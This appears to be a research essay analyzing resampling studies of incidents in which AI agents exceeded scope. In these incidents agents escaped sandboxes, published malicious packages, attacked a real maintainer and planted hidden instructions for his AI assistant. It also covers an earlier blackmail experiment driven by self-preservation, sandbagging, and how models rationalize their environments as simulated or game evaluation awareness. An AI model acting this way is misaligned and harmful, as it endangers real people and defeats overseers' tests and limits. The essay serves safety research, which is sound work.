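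Suppose the electricity supplier's agent closed the customer's complaint without correcting her bill. Researchers could go back to just before that and add a log entry showing that the account is in the live customer database. If the agent then corrected the bill more often, that would be good evidence that it treats real customers better than simulated ones.

*Thought Branches* (2025), an early use of resampling, followed Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment, in which models facing replacement sometimes threatened to reveal damaging information about someone. It took 20 pieces of reasoning that had led to blackmail from each of four models and ran 100 continuations for every sentence. This can show which sentences made blackmail more likely. It sorted the sentences into types such as urgency, leverage and self-preservation, but had no separate type for doubts about whether the scenario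 was real. The 2026 experiments apply the same logic to evidence about the model's surroundings.

Resampling has a weakness for long tasks because researchers rerun only the end of a trajectory, so the model inherits everything it did earlier. Anthropic warns that a model may misbehave in a rerun partly because it is continuing harmful behaviour already in the record. The results therefore show how a model responds to new evidence after those earlier actions, which may differ from how it would have responded at the start.

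### Stronger signs of reality, same actions

Anthropic's researchers returned to two early moments in the Mythos 5 incident. At action 58, the model was still exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, it was about to settle on its plan to publish a malicious package. The researchers edited the previous tool result or inserted a new one to give stronger evidence of either the real internet or a simulation, for example by including genuine or fake certificate details. They then let the model continue for five turns.

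The edits changed what Mythos 5 said, but they did not significantly change how often it acted outside its sandbox. At action 67, it said that its target might be real in about 11% of unedited reruns, 88% of those with stronger signs of reality, and almost none of those with signs of a simulation. It acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns in all three conditions. At action 58, that rate varied between 74% and 89%, but the difference was not significant. In one rerun, the model said that it seemed to be looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

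This counts against the idea that Mythos 5's behaviour depended on what it concluded about its surroundings. If it had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence that it was on the real internet should have made it attack less.

However, saying that a target might be real is a weak statement, and the model may not have taken the possibility very seriously. At the end of the reruns, the researchers asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that they might in 17% of cases with the stronger evidence, 10% without it and 3% with signs of a simulation. The error bars for the first two figures overlap. The added evidence may have led the model to mention that the target could be real without changing its judgement much.

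### A plain statement worked better

The researchers then added one line to a tool result, telling Mythos 5 that the machine was a live host on the public internet, not an emulated service or a replica. After reading this, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. So Mythos 5 could respond to evidence of reality, but only when the evidence was explicit.

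A real server presents a certificate, takes a plausible time to reply and keeps a record of what the agent did yesterday, but it doesn't usually display a message saying that it isn't a replica. The argument about long tasks relies on these ordinary signs, and when Anthropic made some of them stronger, the model's actions barely changed. A simulator could easily print the sentence that did change them, and the researchers inserted it into a rerun that was itself partly simulated.

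Resampling gave a similar result for the internal research model, which had backed off in only 5.5% of Anthropic's reruns after recognising a real company. When the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, it never backed off, so the real name had some effect.

Changing the model's own reasoning had a far larger effect. The researchers wrote the opening of its next piece of reasoning and let it continue. The model backed off in every rerun when they wrote that the situation was real, in none when they wrote that the internet was simulated, and in 14% when they wrote a neutral opening. An agent that is fully convinced it is dealing with a real company may therefore behave well. But writing the conclusion into the model's reasoning skips the step of interpreting the evidence, which is where the model had gone wrong.

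In another experiment, Anthropic replayed the model's long deliberation about the internet and showed it only unambiguous signs that the internet was real. In every rerun, the model interpreted these signs correctly and left the real targets alone, then began to search for other targets that might be simulated.

The model may have looked for another target partly because it had no way to give up. The researchers added an instruction saying that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. When they restarted the model at the point where its target disappeared, it ended the task within four turns every time. When they restarted it during the later deliberation, after it had begun to look for another target, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time.

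### Why old evidence may count for less

Anthropic also tested how long a warning lasts. The researchers inserted a message near points where Mythos 5 had done harm, saying that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the message was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own work came after the message, and in 40% when three turns did. The researchers call this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents they studied in depth.

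Under Bayes' rule, an observation from step 10 multiplies the odds at step 1,000 by the same factor as at step 11, unless later evidence makes it redundant. If Mythos 5 treats signs of reality as it treated this message, its own recent work can outweigh what it learned earlier, and a long task may not build up the confidence that Bayes' rule predicts. The comparison is loose, because the message was an instruction rather than evidence about the internet. But the message lost more than half of its effect in three turns, which is fast for a model that worked through almost 1,900 actions.

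### Opus 4.7 responded to signs about permission

Opus 4.7 already accepted that it had reached a real company, so more evidence of this should have made little difference. Anthropic's researchers tested this by adding a domain registration record showing that the business had existed for years. They also tried two edits that concerned permission rather than whether the company was real.

| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company's system | Reruns that went beyond reading |
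|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| Registration record of an established business | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The record had almost no effect, while the notice cut the rate by two-thirds and nearly eliminated attempts to change data, scan the system or get around its login. Without such edits, Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

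The model's answers to questions show how little its doubts affected what it did. When Anthropic asked what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 47% that it belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, and 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. An engineer who thought there was a one in four chance of breaking into a stranger's database would normally check first. The model had the right information about whether the company was real, and it was uncertain enough about permission to justify stopping.

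Stating permissions more clearly also changed GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in the institute's simulated security exercises. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often acted outside its permitted scope and added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The number of runs with the most severe form of attack fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Astra often said that its surroundings were fabricated, so it probably didn't need to believe the targets were real to respond to the instruction. Simulations can therefore test whether an agent respects limits more easily than whether it cares about real people, because limits still apply in a simulation.

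### Sixteen corrections to a summary

The UK institute ran a different kind of resampling experiment on an incident from its own testing, in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real maintainer's project. Järviniemi and colleagues cut the record off just before the model submitted the code, then produced a compaction summary of the model's work up to that point. They made the summary's wording neutral and added up to 16 clarifications, as though the model had learned them earlier in the task.

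The clarifications covered much more than whether the maintainer was real. According to one, the agent was on the live public internet, not in a sandbox. According to another, the maintainer's account had existed long before the exercise. According to others, he was not an authorised target, the attack would affect real people, and it wouldn't lead to the flag.

The researchers ran 25 continuations for each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, with different random selections. In each, Mythos 5 could keep working for up to 50 auditor turns with simulated tools. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer.

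After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every observed run, even after all 16 clarifications. It attacked in 25 of 25 runs, so its true attack rate under those conditions is probably at least 89% (at 95% confidence).

They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo anything it had already done to the maintainers. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs, which is a large improvement on 25 of 25 but a bad result for such an explicit instruction. The 16 clarifications had only described the situation and left the model to work out that it should stop.

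Anthropic's plain statement about a live host stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route, but a similar statement in the institute's summary did not. Several differences may explain this. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result, while the institute's was one sentence in a long summary, and the momentum effect suggests that recent text has more influence. The institute's agent had also already created a working GitHub account and posted a message with hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI assistant, while Anthropic's agent was still choosing its plan. Finally, Anthropic let the model run for only a few turns, so it had less time to return to the attack.

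The edited summary also contradicted itself. It described the maintainer as real and out of scope, but its ranked list of next steps still included sending him code with a hidden payload. A model could therefore attack simply because it trusted the list more than the corrections, rather than because of some deeper reason for ignoring the evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues also counted preparing for a harmful action as continuing the attack, so not all 25 runs necessarily ended with an attempt to attack the maintainer. These points make the result less extreme, but they don't explain why the model gave the right answer when asked but acted against it while working.

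### When a model's answers and actions disagree

Järviniemi and colleagues report that, like Mythos 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol frequently continued the attack under conditions where they said it would harm real people. Of the seven models in this comparison, only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it was too likely to recognise the simulation.

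The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and at most a slight one in Mythos 5.1 and the two GPT models. A question about harm prompts the model to think about consequences, and it may say yes even if it is still unsure who the maintainer is. Asking about harm is therefore a sensitive way to find the gap, but it may overstate how settled the model's judgement was.

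The models may also not have considered harm at all while they worked. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Asking the question may have prompted a judgement that the model would not otherwise have made. This would still be a serious failing, but a prompt to consider who might be affected could help, whereas it might do little for a model that thinks about the harm and goes ahead anyway.

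Robot control provides an example of the second. *SayDo* gave six models 11 laboratory and household tasks in which following a harmless-sounding instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene. In 73% of the episodes where a model took the dangerous action, it had already flagged the hazard. For instance, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash poured bleach into hydrochloric acid after working out that this would release chlorine gas and deciding to mention it in its report.

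The models in *SayDo* rarely said that their surroundings were simulated, so they don't seem to have needed that belief to justify their actions. They often cited the instruction instead. In one task, a Salmonella culture would go into a fridge meant for reagents. DeepSeek found the culture in the records and declined. After the operator reassured it, DeepSeek complied, reasoning that the operator had overruled it. It did this in nine of ten episodes in the version where it controlled a simulated robot arm.

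The same study shows that a model's answers in conversation can be a poor guide to its actions. The share of unsafe episodes rose from 14% when models advised on an imagined robot to 47% when they controlled the simulated arm. Nearly all the increase came from the three models with publicly available weights, and DeepSeek's rate rose from 2% to 80%. The three closed models showed no measurable increase, so acting over many steps does not inevitably produce this gap.

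Results also varied a lot when Anthropic reran the real incident records with other models. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its package plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23% of reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in 100%. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the internal research model had turned to its target's neighbours. The Opus 5 figures cover a single turn after another model's work, so they don't predict what Opus 5 would do over a full task. They show that a model can respond well to one record and badly to another, which makes a general ranking from a few reruns unreliable.

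### The case for biased reasoning

The UK institute and Anthropic both conclude that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in ways that let it keep going. The most direct support is that fresh copies of the model, with no attack under way, read single tool results from the incident much more accurately than Mythos 5 had during its run. A lack of ability therefore probably doesn't explain its errors.

The institute also asked models to investigate the maintainer over several turns and then report their findings. Järviniemi and colleagues say Mythos 5 never concluded that he was real, while the other models did in most runs. Mythos 5 collected more information without changing its answer, which is weak support for the idea that longer contact with the world corrects mistakes. However, the tool results were simulated, and the researchers admit it is unclear what a model should have concluded from them.

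Bias would also explain why different models made different mistakes. Mythos 5 denied that the internet was real. Opus 4.7 accepted that the company was real but assumed it had permission. When the research model could no longer deny that one set of targets was real, it looked for others that might not be. In each case the model reached whichever conclusion still allowed it to work on the task.

Some of this has a less sinister explanation. A model trained largely in simulations may read ambiguous evidence as a sign of another simulation, even if it has nothing to gain. The prompt's claim that there was no internet access also gave Mythos 5 a reason for doubt, which the fresh copies did not have.

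All the clearly invalid justifications that the institute recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This pattern is limited evidence about the models because he was real in the original incident, so a model arguing that he was real had good evidence to cite and less need for bad arguments. The researchers also compiled their 15 types of invalid justification from answers they had already seen, so the list may fit some models better than others.

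A better test would make it convenient for the model to conclude that something is real. Suppose an agent is allowed to finish its task only if a certain customer is real, but the evidence suggests that she is simulated. A model that habitually suspects simulations would still call her simulated, while a model that favours whatever conclusion permits its plan would call her real. Neither investigation describes such an experiment.

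Training seems to affect how strong the bias is. Anthropic built 12 simulated scenarios that invite biased reasoning and had a model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. Several older models, including Opus 4.6, scored worse than Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 was not the most biased model on this test, despite its record in the incident.

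Anthropic also compared two versions of Mythos 5 with the same early training. One then trained on more exercises in respecting limits, some of which rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. It averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. If such training can reduce the bias, the failure to learn from real feedback depends at least partly on the particular model, and results for Mythos 5 may be a poor guide to its successors.

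### Does believing in a simulation permit harm?

A model that thinks nobody can be hurt may do things it would never do to real people. Anthropic's replication of its incidents fits this idea. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Whenever Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm, they had said that the environment was simulated. They concluded this less often than Mythos 5 and were also less likely to do harm when they did.

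The pattern is suggestive but doesn't establish the cause, because a model that had already decided to attack could use the fact that it was in a simulation as an excuse. Experiments that tested this directly had mixed results. The research model rarely backed off, and it never did when told that the internet was simulated. Adding signs of a simulation did not significantly change how often Mythos 5 acted outside its sandbox.

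The UK institute's 100 simulated scenarios allow a comparison across eight models. Järviniemi and colleagues report how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and which reason it mainly gave in the runs where it didn't:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
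| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Astra called its tool results fabricated far more often than any other model did, and its attack rate was much higher than those of the earlier GPT models. Souly and colleagues think recognising the simulation may have led to some of Astra's attacks, because it sometimes justified them by saying the environment was simulated. But Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and Mythos 5, which rarely called its tool results fabricated, had almost twice Astra's attack rate. So recognising fake tool results can't be the main reason attack rates differ between models.

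Ability also affects the rates. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking. A more capable version with the same attitude might have gotten past them. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because it ran out of room for its own text in 153 of 200 runs.

Comparing two versions of one model suggests that training matters a great deal. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. Both versions faced the same kind of simulation. The extra training could have changed how readily the variant recognised the simulation, but a greater willingness to cheat is a simpler explanation.

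### Does suspecting an alignment test prevent harm?

The main doubt about Opus 5.5's zero is that a model that thinks someone is grading its conduct has a reason to behave well whether or not anyone can be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether Anthropic's newer models behaved better because their alignment had improved or because they suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned this suspicion while working, but when the researchers asked it what the test was for, it answered correctly 45% of the time.

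Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver an attack in 300 runs, so its true rate of attempts in these scenarios is probably below 1%. More runs of the same scenarios would make that estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

In *SayDo*, all three models with public weights were less often unsafe in episodes where they suspected they were being evaluated, by 15 percentage points for DeepSeek. But models both suspected this more often and acted more safely when they gave a single answer, so some of the association could come from the setting alone. Even if suspicion caused the whole difference and had the same effect in every setting, it would explain only a small part of the increase in DeepSeek's unsafe behavior from 2% to 80%.

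A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better, because it may misjudge what the test rewards. In the *SayDo* episode with the bleach, DeepSeek guessed that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done". In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of how its model o3 reasoned about grading and oversight at different stages of training. In alignment tests, o3 said it suspected such a test in 2% of runs early in this training and in 20.6% later. Yet its rate of misconduct rose or stayed high in many of these tests.

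o3's misconduct sometimes rose or fell with its reasoning about grading and oversight. In one test, a high score would supposedly stop the model's release, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, reasoning about grading and oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another test, about falsifying records, both fell sharply. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing it down. These changes occurred over training and not through controlled edits, but they show that more suspicion doesn't always mean better conduct.

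The effects of the two kinds of awareness can also cancel out. Suppose an agent would attack in 20% of real runs. In a simulated test, half of the runs convince it that nobody can be hurt, and it attacks in 35% of those. In the other half, it suspects an alignment test and attacks in 5%. The average matches the real rate of 20%, even though the test changed the agent's behaviour in both halves. If a developer then removed only the signs of an alignment test, the agent would attack more often, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the test had become more accurate.

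To separate these effects, researchers would need to rerun the task and independently vary whether the target appears real and whether anyone appears to be judging the agent's conduct. Existing experiments mostly change one at a time. Anthropic's certificate edits changed the evidence about whether the target was real, while the explicit test cue that Li and colleagues gave browser agents changed the evidence about whether they were being evaluated.

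### The reruns were simulated too

When Anthropic reran more than one turn, another Claude model wrote the tool results. The UK institute also simulated all tool results in its reruns, using material from the original incident where it could. The researchers had good reason to simulate the results, since they were trying to provoke attacks on real people. But it means they used the edits to tell the models they were on the real internet when they were not.

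This creates a problem for scoring. In the institute's experiment, the right answer to whether the attack would harm a real person was yes, because the maintainer in the original incident was real. But no attack in the rerun could reach him. A perceptive model could notice this, call him simulated and be marked wrong. It could also answer yes based on the story it had read, then attack because it recognised that the tools were fake, which would be indistinguishable from a gap between judgement and action.

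This is unlikely to be the whole explanation for Mythos 5. During the institute's reruns, it rarely considered whether its tools were simulated, and it had attacked the real maintainer on the live internet while making similar claims about him. There is more doubt about models such as Opus 5, because the institute observed the gap between their words and actions only in simulation.

Rerunning a single turn avoids much of the difficulty. Anthropic compared how several models would take the next step from the incident records. Everything before that step came from the original run, including feedback from real websites and companies. The researchers only needed to see what each model tried to do, so nobody had to invent a reply. As in OpenAI's replays, the models were given real past feedback but could not affect the real world.

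Longer reruns on real systems would require people who agree to take part. A colleague of the researchers could maintain a real software project on GitHub, and the agent could reach it over a connection that blocked every other project. The agent would get real replies throughout the run, while the researchers varied what it learned about the maintainer and about its permission to contact him. The researchers would still have to contain any malicious code, and the test would cover only a small part of the internet.
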